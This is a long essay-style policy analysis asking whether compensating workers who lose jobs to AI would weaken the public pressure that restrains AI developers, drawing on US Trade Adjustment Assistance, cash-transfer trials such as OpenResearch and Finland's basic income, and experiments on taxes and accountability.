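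But older Americans used their new influence to protect their pensions. They wrote to Congress about cost-of-living increases, and Campbell's evidence gives no reason to think that a secure retirement also made them keener to regulate industry. By the same logic, compensation for jobs lost to AI would produce a lobby for compensation. That lobby might help to restrain developers if the programme gave the public a say in the companies, as Sanders's bill would. It might do the opposite if payments rose and fell with the companies' profits, as a dividend from AI shares could, because recipients would then have a reason to protect those profits. Alaskans, who receive an oil dividend, are already in a similar position.

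### Anger as a regulator

Some people accept that anger over jobs puts pressure on developers but doubt that it produces good rules. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supports heavier taxes first on moral grounds, because he expects AI to create extreme inequality. His second, more practical argument appeals to billionaires' self-interest by warning them of a bad tax "designed by a mob."

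In the later essay that introduced Anthropic's plans for regulation and jobs, he argues more broadly that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for economic anxiety. He expects such anxieties to keep coming out indirectly until people see convincing answers to them. A town that turns away a data centre does not make any model safer, so if he is right, much of the anger is misdirected.

The rules that Amodei wants are much narrower. Before the government decided whether to block a model, outside testers would examine it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A worker afraid of losing a job has no particular reason to demand these rules. Anger can also turn into intimidation. Saunders notes the case of an Indianapolis councilman who was targeted with thirteen bullets and a note on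 the door reading "No Data Centers".

Hall expects the anger to be worst in what he calls "jobless prosperity", when people lose their jobs during a boom. He told Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that most people suffer together in an ordinary recession, but in a boom the unemployed would see investors and business owners doing very well. He writes in his essay for Free Systems that voters might then stop the boom. He doesn't think this backlash has begun, because AI has hardly affected jobs yet. If it comes before anyone has prepared good policies, he expects bad populist ones instead.

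Hall doubts that companies can provide compensation. He says the social contracts that the labs propose "cannot work", because affected people usually have to extract such deals from the powerful and because nobody knows yet how many jobs AI will take. He wants the labs to publish data on displacement and help design triggers that would start support automatically, while the people affected negotiate the terms. He shares Amodei's fear of badly designed policies, but not the hope that an early offer from the industry would prevent them.

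Amodei also has a large interest in the outcome. Anthropic's value depends on its freedom to build and sell models, and a tax on profits would hurt it much less than a moratorium. The tax would also have cost Anthropic nothing until it made a profit. When his warning appeared in January, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors it was on track to break even by the end of 2028. But he also asks for rules that could stop his own company's products, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. His opinion deserves some weight, but "mob" is the wrong word for an electorate that votes for a higher tax than billionaires would choose.

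The bigger weakness is that legislators may pass no rules at all if the public is calm. Amodei writes that policymakers have become unusually open to action, and he lists "a remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches to AI" among the causes. He calls public concern "democratic accountability working as it should". If the backlash helped make policymakers open to his testing rules, a payment that prevented it might have left them unwilling to act. However, California passed a law in 2025 that makes developers disclose their safety procedures, well before any mass job losses, and Anthropic supported it. Legislators can evidently pass modest rules without pressure from angry workers, but it is much less certain that they would give a regulator the power to block a model under the same conditions.

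### Keeping people poor to keep them angry

Suppose all these arguments fail, and compensation would quiet people who would otherwise force through strong rules on AI. Anyone who opposed compensation for that reason would be asking people who had lost their jobs to stay poor so that their anger could protect everybody else. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and this looks like a clear case of doing so. The workers have not agreed to the plan, and most of those who would benefit from safer AI would give up nothing for it.

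The plan is also a bad gamble for the workers. In the invented campaign, a worker without compensation spends 4 on campaigning and loses another 10 if the rule fails. If the campaign has an even chance of success, that worker's expected loss is 9, compared with a loss of 3 for a worker who receives 70% compensation and stays at home.

Widerquist ends his case for giving people a basic income by writing that "it is cruel not to". He is thinking of employers, who can offer bad jobs because the alternative is destitution. His book describes how advantaged people have forced disadvantaged people to serve them throughout history. The same charge would apply to a comfortable AI safety campaigner who preferred displaced workers to remain desperate, although the campaigner would want their anger rather than their labour.

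Anyone who would withhold the money therefore bears the burden of proof. They would have to show that compensation weakens the checks, that the lost checks would have prevented a harm worse than the hardship, and that there is no kinder way to keep the checks. The last may be the hardest to show, since Sanders's bill combines payments with voting shares and Anthropic's proposals combine income support with mandatory testing. Even Hertz, Liu and Bélisle-Pipon, who criticize AI dividends, do not defend withholding help.

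This argument is about what a government ought to do, and a government could be right to pay people and still end up with weaker oversight of AI. The argument also loses some force as the danger grows, because a catastrophe would harm displaced workers too, so a rule that prevented it would benefit them. It also doesn't apply to people who refuse the money themselves. A union that rejects a pay-off because its members would rather have limits on automation is using its own leverage for its own ends.

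### Where the two sides part

Some of this disagreement is about values, but most of it turns on five questions of fact.

- Do people who receive compensation stop demanding restrictions? Critics expect the demand to fade once a payment covers enough of the loss. Supporters expect people to go on wanting their jobs, and to have more time and money to fight for them. Compensation for workers hurt by imports offers a direct test.
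- Does unearned money make citizens passive? Social Security recipients became more active, but they had paid in for years and had a specific programme to defend. A cheque that arrives whatever people have done might have a different effect. Cash experiments can isolate the effect of money, although most of them are small and short.
- Does a government that depends on AI revenue regulate less? None of the arguments for compensation answers this, because all of them are about citizens. Oil states have lived with this kind of dependence for longest.
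- Does the settlement last? Supporters rely on recipients to defend their payments, as older Americans did in 1981. Critics doubt that people whose work nobody needs could stop a government or a company from going back on the deal.
- Does anger over jobs restrain developers in the first place? If the rules that bind them come mainly from security officials, courts and people who fear dangerous models, then compensation has little to weaken, and the first two questions matter much less than both sides assume.

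## Trade bargains: does paying the losers quiet demands for restriction?

For sixty years, supporters of free trade have hoped that compensating people who lose from imports would stop them from demanding limits on imports. Hertz and Liu fear that AI dividends would have the same kind of effect. Free traders reason that open markets bring the winners more than they cost the losers. Suppose cheaper goods and new export orders are worth 100 to most of a country and cost its factory workers 30. The government can tax the winners 35, use 30 to repay the workers in full and 5 to run the scheme, and still leave the winners 65 ahead.

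In 1982 the political scientist John Ruggie argued that Western governments had rebuilt world trade after 1945 on a bargain like this, which he called embedded liberalism. Governments opened their markets, as liberals wanted, but embedded them in welfare states that protected people from the consequences. If the bargain worked, it supports the premise that payment removes people's reason to demand restrictions, although the restrictions in this case were tariffs and not limits on AI.

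The bargain is hard to test with total government spending, because most of that spending has little to do with trade (Rickard 2015, *Compensating the Losers*). The United States offers a better test because it ran a programme solely for workers harmed by imports.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 to 2022

President Kennedy proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) as part of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which let him negotiate large tariff cuts. Unions represented many of the factory workers those cuts would expose to competition and had enough influence in Congress to hold up the bill. The Cato Institute, which wants to abolish the programme, describes it as a political tool to mute opposition from groups strong enough to block or slow freer trade. Unions needed little persuading at first, and the president of the steelworkers' union had suggested something similar in 1954.

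Kapstein's *Trade Liberalization and the Politics of Trade Adjustment Assistance* reports that their enthusiasm later turned to scepticism. They had good reason, because the original rules were so strict that the Labor Department approved no group of workers until 1969. PBS reports that the government promised to help "but rarely did so". By the early 1970s the AFL-CIO was backing a bill to put quotas on imports.

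After Congress loosened the rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974, a union, a state agency or any three workers from a firm could petition the Labor Department. The form required little more than names, addresses and phone numbers, according to Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*. A federal investigator then had 40 days to contact the employer, its customers and others and decide whether trade had caused the job losses. Workers with an approved petition could get retraining, help finding a job, income support on top of ordinary unemployment benefits and a tax credit for health insurance. Some could also get wage insurance, according to WITA's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2024).

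In April 1976 President Ford refused to restrict shoe imports and instead told officials to speed up assistance for footwear workers and firms. The US International Trade Commission, the federal agency that investigates claims of injury from imports, had found that foreign shoes were seriously harming American shoemakers. But the commission found injury again, and in 1977 President Carter negotiated limits on shoe imports from Taiwan and South Korea.

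Later presidents offered aid in advance to get trade bills through Congress. To win votes for the North American Free Trade Agreement, Congress created a separate scheme for workers displaced by trade with Canada and Mexico. In 2002 it added money for TAA to a bill that renewed the president's fast-track authority, under which Congress can approve or reject a trade deal but cannot amend it. Senator Don Nickles of Oklahoma said the money was there "to encourage people to vote for it".

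The programme's legal authority ran out on 1 July 2022, so the Labor Department stopped accepting petitions for anyone who lost a job after 30 June and had not resumed when Balcazar and Lee published their paper in August 2025.

### Aid and requests for tariffs

The most direct evidence that the aid reduced demands for restriction comes from Kim and Pelc (2021), *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*. The paper traces requests for antidumping duties to the counties they came from. These duties are extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell in America at unfairly low prices, and both American producers and unions can request them. Fewer requests came from counties where workers had a history of winning TAA petitions.

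Kim and Pelc controlled for how hard imports had hit each county. Without that control, aid and requests for tariffs would seem to rise together, because many people apply for aid and many firms ask for tariffs where imports have ruined an industry such as furniture. Kim and Pelc found the same result when they repeated the test within the steel industry alone. Steel companies use antidumping law heavily, so this test rules out the possibility that the assisted counties simply had industries that seldom ask for tariffs.

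In The Hill's *China should demand that the US compensate American workers hurt by trade*, Pelc suggests that aid might reduce demands for protection by raising workers' later earnings. Workers who got Trade Adjustment Assistance earned $50,000 more over the following decade than those who did not. A former steelworker with a decent new job has less to gain from a tariff on steel. Pelc concludes that China should want America to compensate its own workers, because those who get too little demand barriers against Chinese goods.

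The comparison is still not an experiment, so counties could differ in ways that the controls miss. For example, a factory that has closed permanently leaves behind many workers who qualify for aid but no company to ask for a tariff. Companies also file many antidumping requests themselves, so the people who received aid were often not the ones who stopped asking for protection. Aid may have made unions less willing to join their employers' campaigns, or it may have affected local politicians. Either effect would matter for AI, but neither is the same as displaced workers deciding not to campaign for restrictions.

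Kim and Pelc found that successful petitions brought a significant electoral benefit to Democratic candidates, whose party has generally wanted to expand the programme. Some voters in assisted counties apparently noticed the help and rewarded it. Compensation could therefore reduce one kind of pressure while strengthening the party more inclined to regulate. The invented campaign leaves out this possibility.

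The Cato Institute objects that antidumping duties are only one form of protection. A company can also ask for countervailing duties, which offset a foreign government's subsidies, or for a temporary "safeguard" tariff against a surge in imports. A count of antidumping requests misses these, as well as the steel tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2018 on national security grounds. But this would overturn Kim and Pelc's result only if counties that received aid turned to these other forms of protection more than other counties did, and Cato offers no evidence that they did.

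Cato's other objection, which applies more directly to AI, is that a special programme for trade encourages people to blame trade, although a Ball State University study attributed about 88% of American job displacement to productivity gains. Cato would prefer to help displaced workers whatever caused their job loss. By the same reasoning, a payment labelled as compensation for AI would imply to recipients that AI had taken their jobs, and could turn them against the industry that paid for it. Leicht and Ball's plan to pay firms for hiring junior workers avoids that implication, and a dividend paid to everyone would imply it only weakly.

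### Legislators who want both

Rickard examined Senate votes between 1980 and 2004 and found that about 70% of senators who voted against freer trade also voted to spend more on TAA, while those who voted for freer trade split evenly. To compare the same senators, she paired votes that were only about TAA funding with votes on trade policy in the same Congress or the next. The result suggests that aid and restriction are not straightforward substitutes, because if they were, politicians who opposed freer trade would have little interest in aid.

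Cato cites the 70% as a sign that critics of trade simply pursue both policies at once. That is a fair description of the senators, since a senator from a steel state gives up nothing by voting for a tariff and for aid in case the tariff fails. Rickard calls the aid a "second line of defense". But we can learn little from this about whether constituents, such as steelworkers, still want a tariff once they have received the aid.

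The even split among supporters of trade is more informative, because those from states with more workers in export industries were more likely to vote for the aid. Rickard's explanation is that exporters had the most to lose from a backlash, so they saw a reason to pay for aid that could prevent one. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution* (2014) found a similar effect in votes on eleven free trade agreements, which had better prospects in Congress when members could expect TAA money to follow. The promise of compensation can evidently help a bill pass, whether or not the payments later change anyone's mind.

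Compensation can also fail to quiet demands for restriction. By June 2015, Congress had tied an extension of TAA to a bill giving President Obama fast-track authority. Unions urged House Democrats to vote against the aid, even though union members benefited from it, because its defeat would stop the trade bill. The House voted it down. Republican leaders then separated the two measures, and both became law within weeks. *This year Trade Adjustment Assistance has been a stumbling block* (Rickard 2015) describes how the aid had become an obstacle to the trade deals it was meant to help.

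The unions' tactics fit an argument in *The Promise and Perversity of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Burgoon and Hiscox, 2016). Retraining moves workers out of declining industries, which costs their unions members, so union officials have a reason to thwart it. Voters who oppose trade deals also tend to turn against aid when politicians offer it as part of a deal, even if they would gain from it. On this account, the programme grew when a president needed votes for a trade bill and shrank afterwards.

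The pro-restriction side of AI politics already looks similar. Sanders has proposed both a pause on data centres and a fund that would pay every American. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, the few speakers who called for compensation were almost all on the left, and the radical left also advocated restriction most strongly. These politicians are unlikely to drop their demands for limits in return for payments. A developer that hoped to exchange payments for lighter rules would need votes from legislators who already favour the industry, much as the exporters' senators favoured trade, and those legislators have so far shown little interest in compensation.

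### Late payments

Many workers who qualified for TAA received it late or not at all. Pelc partly blames a certification process so complicated that many eligible workers never applied. *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?* (Kim and Pelc, 2020) measured how much the aid rose when imports cost an area jobs. Earlier researchers had concluded that it barely responded, and that disability insurance and early retirement filled the gap. Kim and Pelc found it 1.7 to 3.3 times more responsive than those estimates implied, but much less responsive than it had been in the 1990s. The places where it responded least were also more likely to swing towards Trump in 2016.

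This pattern is consistent with their study of tariff requests, since one would expect it if aid keeps protectionist feeling down and its absence lets that feeling grow. But places that the programme failed may have had other reasons to swing to Trump. Balcazar and Lee dealt with this problem by using differences in speed between the investigators who handled petitions. The Labor Department had only 20 to 30 investigators at a time, and it assigned petitions mainly by workload, regardless of where the workers lived. Some investigators were consistently slower than others, and whether a county drew a slow one was close to a matter of luck. Any political difference between counties with slow and fast investigators therefore probably came from the delay itself.

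In 2009 a decision on a petition took 153 days on average, nearly four times the legal limit. Over that time a worker on $60,000 a year would lose about $25,000 in pay, and ordinary unemployment benefit would replace only part of it. In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, delays about 100 days longer raised Trump's share of the 2016 vote by 2.8 to 3 percentage points. Balcazar and Lee think the effect appeared there because unions spread the news, and their interviews with union members support this. Delay had much the same effect whether or not the investigator eventually approved the petition.

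Surveys show that slow aid made union members angrier with the government. Where decisions on aid took about 72 days longer, disapproval of the president rose by 4.4 points among union members and did not rise among other people. In a smaller survey, longer delays lowered trust in government by 9 points. Yet people's views on trade policy, such as limits on imports, did not change significantly. In 2016 the candidate running against the governing party also promised tariffs. Without that promise, the same anger might not have led to more protection.

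The invented campaign shows why reliability matters. Workers in it stopped campaigning once compensation covered more than 60% of their loss. Suppose the government promises 70%, but workers doubt the promise because they have seen too many neighbours wait in vain. If they think they have an even chance of being paid, the promise is worth only 35% of the loss to them, and they all campaign. They stop campaigning only if they think the chance is above 6 in 7, or about 86%. TAA's record would not have justified that much confidence.

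European evidence also links more generous unemployment benefits with less support for far-right parties. *Welfare state policies and far right party support* (Vlandas and Halikiopoulou, 2022) combined surveys from 14 West European countries with data on welfare policy. Where unemployment benefits were least generous, the predicted chance of voting for the far right was almost 25% for an unemployed person and less than 15% for someone in work. Where benefits were most generous, the gap disappeared. The data cannot prove that benefits caused the difference, since countries with generous benefits differ in many other ways. Permanent staff were also less likely to vote for the far right where laws made it harder to dismiss people, so protecting jobs, like replacing wages, may reduce discontent.

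Even if benefits reduce far-right voting, support for limits on AI might not fall much. Chueri and Törnberg found that radical-right parties talk about AI much as the mainstream right does, as something to invest in and adopt. Workers who fear automation are more likely to vote for these parties, but the parties have not taken up their concerns.

### An offer that reduced support

The evidence so far concerns payments to people who had lost income. Offering people money to accept a danger can instead make them less willing to accept it. In the 1990s the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their area, with and without compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that when money was offered, support fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents and from 41.0% to 27.4% among 206 others. The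 size of the offer made no difference.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the fall as "crowding out". Many residents had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty, since the country had to put its waste somewhere. The payment led them to treat it as a sale instead, and they did not like the price. A later Swiss poll, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, suggests that the sense of duty is real, as 84% thought it only fair that Switzerland should store its own waste.

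*Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 people in the state about the plan to bury waste at Yucca Mountain. Offering an annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition, which depended instead on how seriously people took the risk to future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. Most respondents would not have accepted the site without payment, so there was less civic duty for the money to crowd out.

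These surveys asked people about a hypothetical site, and people may answer differently when the offer is real. Money can replace much of a wage lost to trade, but it does not make buried waste any safer. A displaced clerk is in a similar position to the steelworker, while a person who fears a dangerous model, or has to vote on a data centre next door, is closer to the residents of Nevada. Compensation could therefore ease people's worries about jobs without reducing their fear of the technology. If a developer presented a dividend as payment for accepting a risk, some people who had been willing to tolerate the risk might change their minds.

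### Experiments on AI and automation

A direct test for AI would be simple to run. Researchers would promise a random half of a group of workers, say, 70% of their pay if AI took their jobs, then ask the whole group whether the government should restrict AI. The closest experiments each cover part of this design.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic about AI and automation, some read a pessimistic one, and some read a balanced one, roughly equivalent to embedded liberalism, that promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers from it. Compared with people who read nothing, those who read the balanced statement were 4 points more likely to want the government to intervene, and those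 who read the pessimistic one were 6.7 points more likely. But people who read the balanced or the optimistic statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject.

A promise of protection may leave people wanting more from government yet slightly less ready to act, as we would expect if it made them acquiesce. The effect is small, and the statement combined the promise with claims about AI's benefits, so we can't tell which part mattered. Almost 43% of the sample said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, and the pessimistic one received 36%.

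Other experiments suggest that people do not treat compensation and restrictions as interchangeable. Anelli and others, cited by Battiston and colleagues, showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. This changed the taxes and handouts they preferred, and made them more likely to say they would join a union to seek more job protection.

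*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), an Amazon-sponsored study, offers the most encouraging evidence for a company that hopes to pay for goodwill. Workers told they might get a bonus rated automation's effect on their own job security slightly better, by 0.12 to 0.15 points. The prospect of more say over the technology made no reliable difference. But a bonus goes to people who still have jobs, and workers can be optimistic about their own jobs without opposing rules on automation.

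Polls show that the public would welcome compensation, but not which other demands it would replace. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies and gave people short arguments for and against each. Americans strongly supported retraining and compensation for workers hit by AI, and also liked policies that hold AI companies responsible for the disruption. *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025) found that Australians, by contrast, most strongly supported government investment.

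### Which AI schemes would pay on time

Evidence from trade moderately supports the claim that compensation reduces demands for restriction, provided it reaches people promptly, which American trade aid rarely did. Proposals for compensating workers who lose jobs to AI vary widely in how easily they could repeat the failures of trade aid.

A scheme that paid only workers displaced by AI would need an official to decide what caused each layoff, which is likely to be harder than it was for trade. An investigator could ask a steel mill's customers whether they had switched to foreign steel. But a company that cuts its accounts department may be using AI, losing sales or moving the work to another country, and it may not know how much each contributed. If the decisions took five months, as they did in 2009, the workers would have a grievance against the government as well as against AI.

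A universal dividend can be paid without proving that AI caused a job loss, and so can extra help that starts automatically when unemployment passes a set level, as Anthropic and Hall suggest. The payments that are easiest to deliver on time are therefore not the ones that target lost jobs most closely. Generous wage insurance that covered any job loss, whatever the cause, would quickly deliver large payments to the people who had lost most. Of the schemes on offer, it is the most likely to quiet demands to restrict AI that come from lost wages.

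## Do people given money demand less of government?

Unlike wage insurance, a dividend or universal income would also go to nurses and pensioners whose incomes AI had not affected. Hertz and Bélisle-Pipon worry about these people too, because they think a regular payment could make a whole population easier to govern.

Compensation for job loss might lead people to demand less of government in two ways. People who receive a monthly cheque may feel content or may not want to make trouble. They may also stop paying tax. According to an old theory, citizens watch a government because it is spending their money, so a government that lives on other revenue gets less scrutiny. If the clerk who earned $60,000 lost the job, began to receive a dividend, stopped paying income tax and then stopped going to public meetings, we couldn't tell from that case whether the dividend or the end of the tax payments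 was responsible.

Political passivity among compensated workers is an argument against compensation only if the payments cause it. If workers become passive because they no longer pay income tax on their wages, withholding the payments would only leave them poor, because they stop paying that tax whether or not anyone compensates them.

### The OpenResearch trial

The most thorough American test of cash payments is the trial that Bélisle-Pipon cites for its disappointing results on jobs and health. OpenResearch, a nonprofit laboratory that Sam Altman founded, ran the trial, according to The 19th (2024). It randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month with no conditions from 2020 to 2023, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month so that they would keep answering surveys.

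The participants were 21 to 40 years old when they joined and lived in about ten counties each in Illinois and Texas. Their average household income was just under $30,000, so the payment raised it by about 40%. Most of the AI dividends now under discussion would raise income by a smaller percentage.

Altman has an obvious interest in a finding that cash does no harm to democracy, but the researchers had little room to produce one, because they set out their measures in advance in a plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, and took turnout from official voting records. They also asked people whether they had signed a petition, gone to a demonstration or political meeting, contacted a politician or the media, given money to a cause, or tried to persuade others how to vote. Other questions covered news reading and neighbourhood action, such as speaking to a city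 council member about a local problem. They planned to test political knowledge by asking what office John Roberts, the Chief Justice, held. These measures cover most of what citizens do to restrain a company through politics, including the local meetings where towns turn away data centres, but they leave out strikes and union activity.

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found no effect on political participation or engagement from an extra $12,000 a year. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the data rule out a rise in turnout as large as that pattern would imply if money itself were the reason. Broockman, a political scientist at Berkeley, described the result on the podcast *Why Is This Happening?* as a "pretty precise zero effect on voter turnout".

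The researchers could have missed a small effect in either direction. If half of each group votes in an election, with 1,000 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, chance alone can produce a turnout gap of nearly 4 percentage points. The researchers counted every election held during the three years, which should narrow that margin, but a two-point change would still be hard to detect in a trial of this size. They would have noticed if the cash had made a large share of recipients withdraw from politics.

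The result is as much a problem for Widerquist as for Hertz. Widerquist expects a secure income to make people bolder, partly because it gives them time. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes et al., 2024) reports that recipients worked one or two fewer hours a week and spent most of that time on leisure. They did not use the extra money or time for politics. This trial gives no sign that $1,000 a month makes people more willing to campaign, at least when they have no particular cause to fight for.

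Interviews suggest why. Researchers spoke to 156 participants about every six months, and OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that almost all the recipients said the money had not changed their political activity. One became more active after making a friend at a health clinic where both volunteered. Another withdrew from politics because of "too much anger, and rage, and hostility". People in the control group gave the same kinds of reasons, and the money had little to do with any of them.

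### Small changes of attitude

Recipients came to feel slightly warmer towards their own and other racial groups, rating them about 2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated their state's governor more highly, especially in Illinois and in states with Democratic governors, although no governor was involved in the payments. OpenResearch's explanation is that people in a better mood think better of whoever is in office.

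This tiny change in warmth is the closest the trial came to finding pacification. Recipients' party loyalties, trust in institutions and support for democracy stayed the same. The podcast's host, Chris Hayes, pointed out that a shift of one to three points can decide an election, but a one-point change in warmth doesn't mean a one-point change in votes.

The money also barely changed recipients' views on taxing the rich and helping the poor. There was some evidence that they came to see work as more important, and Broockman said they seemed slightly more supportive of work requirements for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. He suggested that they may have wanted to show the interviewer that they would not misuse a handout, or may have credited their own efforts for what the money had let them do.

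Recipients did not become a lobby for more cash either. When asked which policies would help them most, they put cheaper health care, education and housing ahead of cash, and some doubted that a government could run such a scheme as smoothly as the nonprofits had. Older Americans had a permanent programme to defend, Social Security, while the trial's recipients knew from the start that their payments would stop after three years.

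This difference limits what the trial can show about a national settlement. Recipients lived far apart and had no reason to meet, so they could hardly have formed an organisation like AARP. The researchers acknowledge in their plan that people may behave differently when they know a payment is temporary, and that a scattered sample cannot show how attitudes spread through a community. They estimate that covering whole communities would cost billions of dollars.

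The recipients had also not lost their jobs to the people paying them, so the trial cannot show whether workers would drop a grievance against a company that replaced them with software and then paid them $1,000 a month. The planned questions did not cover technology companies either, so the results cannot confirm or rule out Bélisle-Pipon's fear that recipients would come to see those companies' leaders as benefactors.

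### A share of the casino's profits

Payments to members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in western North Carolina, look more like a permanent dividend. In the 1990s a casino opened on the tribe's reservation, and part of the profit went to every adult member, working or not. Researchers had already been following families in the area since 1993 for a study of children's development. The sample included families outside the tribe, who received nothing, so researchers could compare how the two groups changed.

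Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, matched the parents and children in that study to public voting records. The payments averaged about $4,700 a year in 2000 dollars. Precise estimates showed that they had no effect on how often the parents voted, whether the family started out poor or comfortable.

Their children's voting did change. They were between 13 and 17 when the payments began, and those from poorer homes voted more as adults, by 8 to 20 percentage points depending on their age and the measure of voting. Children from better-off homes voted at the same rate as before, so the gap between rich and poor closed. Akee and colleagues found no sign that parents had passed on a new habit of voting, or that mothers' education or moves out of state explained the change. They found weak evidence that it came from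 more children finishing high school on time and from the social skills they gained. In the published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), they conclude that people acquire most of what makes them vote long before they are old enough to vote.

If they are right, a dividend could have almost no political effect on the adults who receive it, and its effect on their children would take ten or fifteen years to appear, too late to influence the rules that governments write for AI in the next few years.

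The casino evidence has an important gap as a model for an AI dividend, because the researchers counted votes in American presidential and midterm elections, while the tribe's own government had far more influence over the casino and its profits. Turnout in tribal elections would be better evidence of whether people who live partly on an industry's profits stop holding that industry to account.

### Payments from the state

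Neither the trial's nonprofits nor the Cherokee casino belonged to the government whose elections the researchers studied. Turnout seems to rise when a national government makes the payments. In 2017 Finland began paying 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month for two years. This was about what they had been receiving in unemployment benefit, so their incomes did not change at first. But they no longer had to look for work to receive the money, and they kept it if they found a job.

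Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, compared the voting records of unemployed people given a basic income with those of 173,222 other unemployed people. Turnout in municipal elections was 36% in the comparison group and about 3 percentage points higher among recipients. Nearly all of the increase came from people who vote in some elections and skip others, whose turnout rose by 6 to 8 points. The effect lasted into parliamentary elections held after the payments had stopped.

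The extra votes came mainly from people who stayed unemployed. Their income was about the same as before, but they no longer had to satisfy officials. People who found work, and so ended up with more money, did not account for the increase. Hirvonen and colleagues think that being trusted with the money made people trust politicians more and feel that the system listened to them. They warn that the comparison between people who did and didn't find work is less reliable than the main result, because the draw did not determine who found work.

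This experiment is the closest of the cash experiments to displacement compensation, because every participant was out of work and the state made the payments. Even so, applying its results to displacement compensation is risky.

Finland registers voters automatically and claiming benefits there carries little shame, so a similar scheme might have a smaller effect in the United States. Recipients, unlike the comparison group, knew they were in an experiment, and taking part in a national trial may itself have made them follow politics more closely. Those who responded most had typically finished secondary school but not gone to university, whereas many of the workers most exposed to AI have degrees and probably vote already.

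Similarly, Victor Araújo estimated that the Renda Básica de Cidadania in Brazil, the largest unconditional cash transfer in Latin America, raised voter turnout by three percentage points.

Broockman thinks the American trial found no effect because its recipients knew the money did not come from the government, so it gave them no new stake in what the government did. He cites work by the political scientist Brian Hamel on two job programmes of the 1930s. One hired people directly and won votes for the Democrats who had created it. The other paid for jobs in private firms, where workers could not easily see the government's role, and won none. American trade aid also fits this pattern, since it helped Democratic candidates in the counties that received it.

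None of these studies found that cash made people vote less. That is reasonably strong evidence against the simplest version of the critics' fear, but voting is only one check. The evidence on petitions, meetings and complaints to politicians comes from the OpenResearch trial alone. The Finnish result also gives some reason for concern, because people who trust politicians more may vote more often yet watch them less closely between elections.

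### Taxes and windfalls

Jonathan Mayhew, a Boston preacher, demanded "no taxation without representation" in 1750, and political scientists later turned the slogan into an explanation of how democracies arise. According to this theory, rulers who needed money had to give taxpayers a say in return, and taxpayers wanted to know where their money went. Governments funded by windfalls such as oil revenue or foreign aid face neither pressure, because the money does not come from citizens. Experiments can test the part of the theory that concerns citizens.

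People may fail to restrain officials because they do not care enough or because they do not know enough. In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler separated these two reasons with an experiment on 1,863 Indonesians. She ran it as part of a public awareness campaign about local government. Some people went through a simulated tax payment, while others learned of windfall revenue. Some in each group also received information about how the government spent its money. Paler then used a survey and a postcard campaign to see who would act.

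The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and to act against incumbent politicians, as the theory predicts. But once people had information about spending, the windfall group cared just as much about misuse as the tax group did. Windfalls seem to make people less curious about public money, and telling them where it goes can make up for that. An AI fund that published clear accounts might therefore face more scrutiny than an oil treasury that kept its accounts secret.

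The political scientist Lucy Martin found a similar result in games she ran in Uganda. Players could punish a leader who shared out a common fund badly, and taxing the players first made them 12% more willing to do so. She explains this by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size.

In a made-up example, one player starts with 10 tokens and pays 5 in tax, and the leader gives back 3. Another player starts with 5, the leader's fund receives 5 from outside, and the leader also gives this player 3. Both players end up with 8 tokens and both leaders keep 2. But the taxed player compares 8 with 10 and feels a loss of 2, while the other compares 8 with 5 and feels a gain of 3.

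### When the source made no difference

A much larger study found no such gap. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, told nationally representative samples in Ghana and Uganda about real sums their governments expected to spend. The amount was always the same, but some people heard it would come from taxes, some from oil and some from aid. Everyone could then sign an anti-corruption petition, send a supportive text message and give money to groups that campaign for better government.

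More than half signed and roughly half gave money, but people who had heard about taxes were no more likely to do either than those who had heard about oil or aid, even if they paid income tax themselves. The researchers put the same statements to more than 500 members of parliament, who also saw little difference between the sources. If the politicians had expected voters to be more vigilant about taxes, their answers should have differed by source.

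The two sets of results are compatible if the effect depends on the experience of paying. Paler and Martin made people go through a payment, while the larger study only told people where money came from. In Ghana and Uganda, most tax revenue comes from value-added tax, which shops include in their prices, so many people pay it without noticing. De la Cuesta and his co-authors suggest this as one reason the word "taxes" had so little effect. They also suggest that people already regarded the oil and the aid as theirs.

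Nearly all the proposed AI taxes would be hidden from citizens. Companies would pay a token tax or an excise on data centres' electricity, and Sanders's tax would take company shares. If taxes like these replaced much of the tax on wages, far fewer Americans would have the experience of paying a tax they can see, which made participants in Paler's and Martin's studies more demanding of government.

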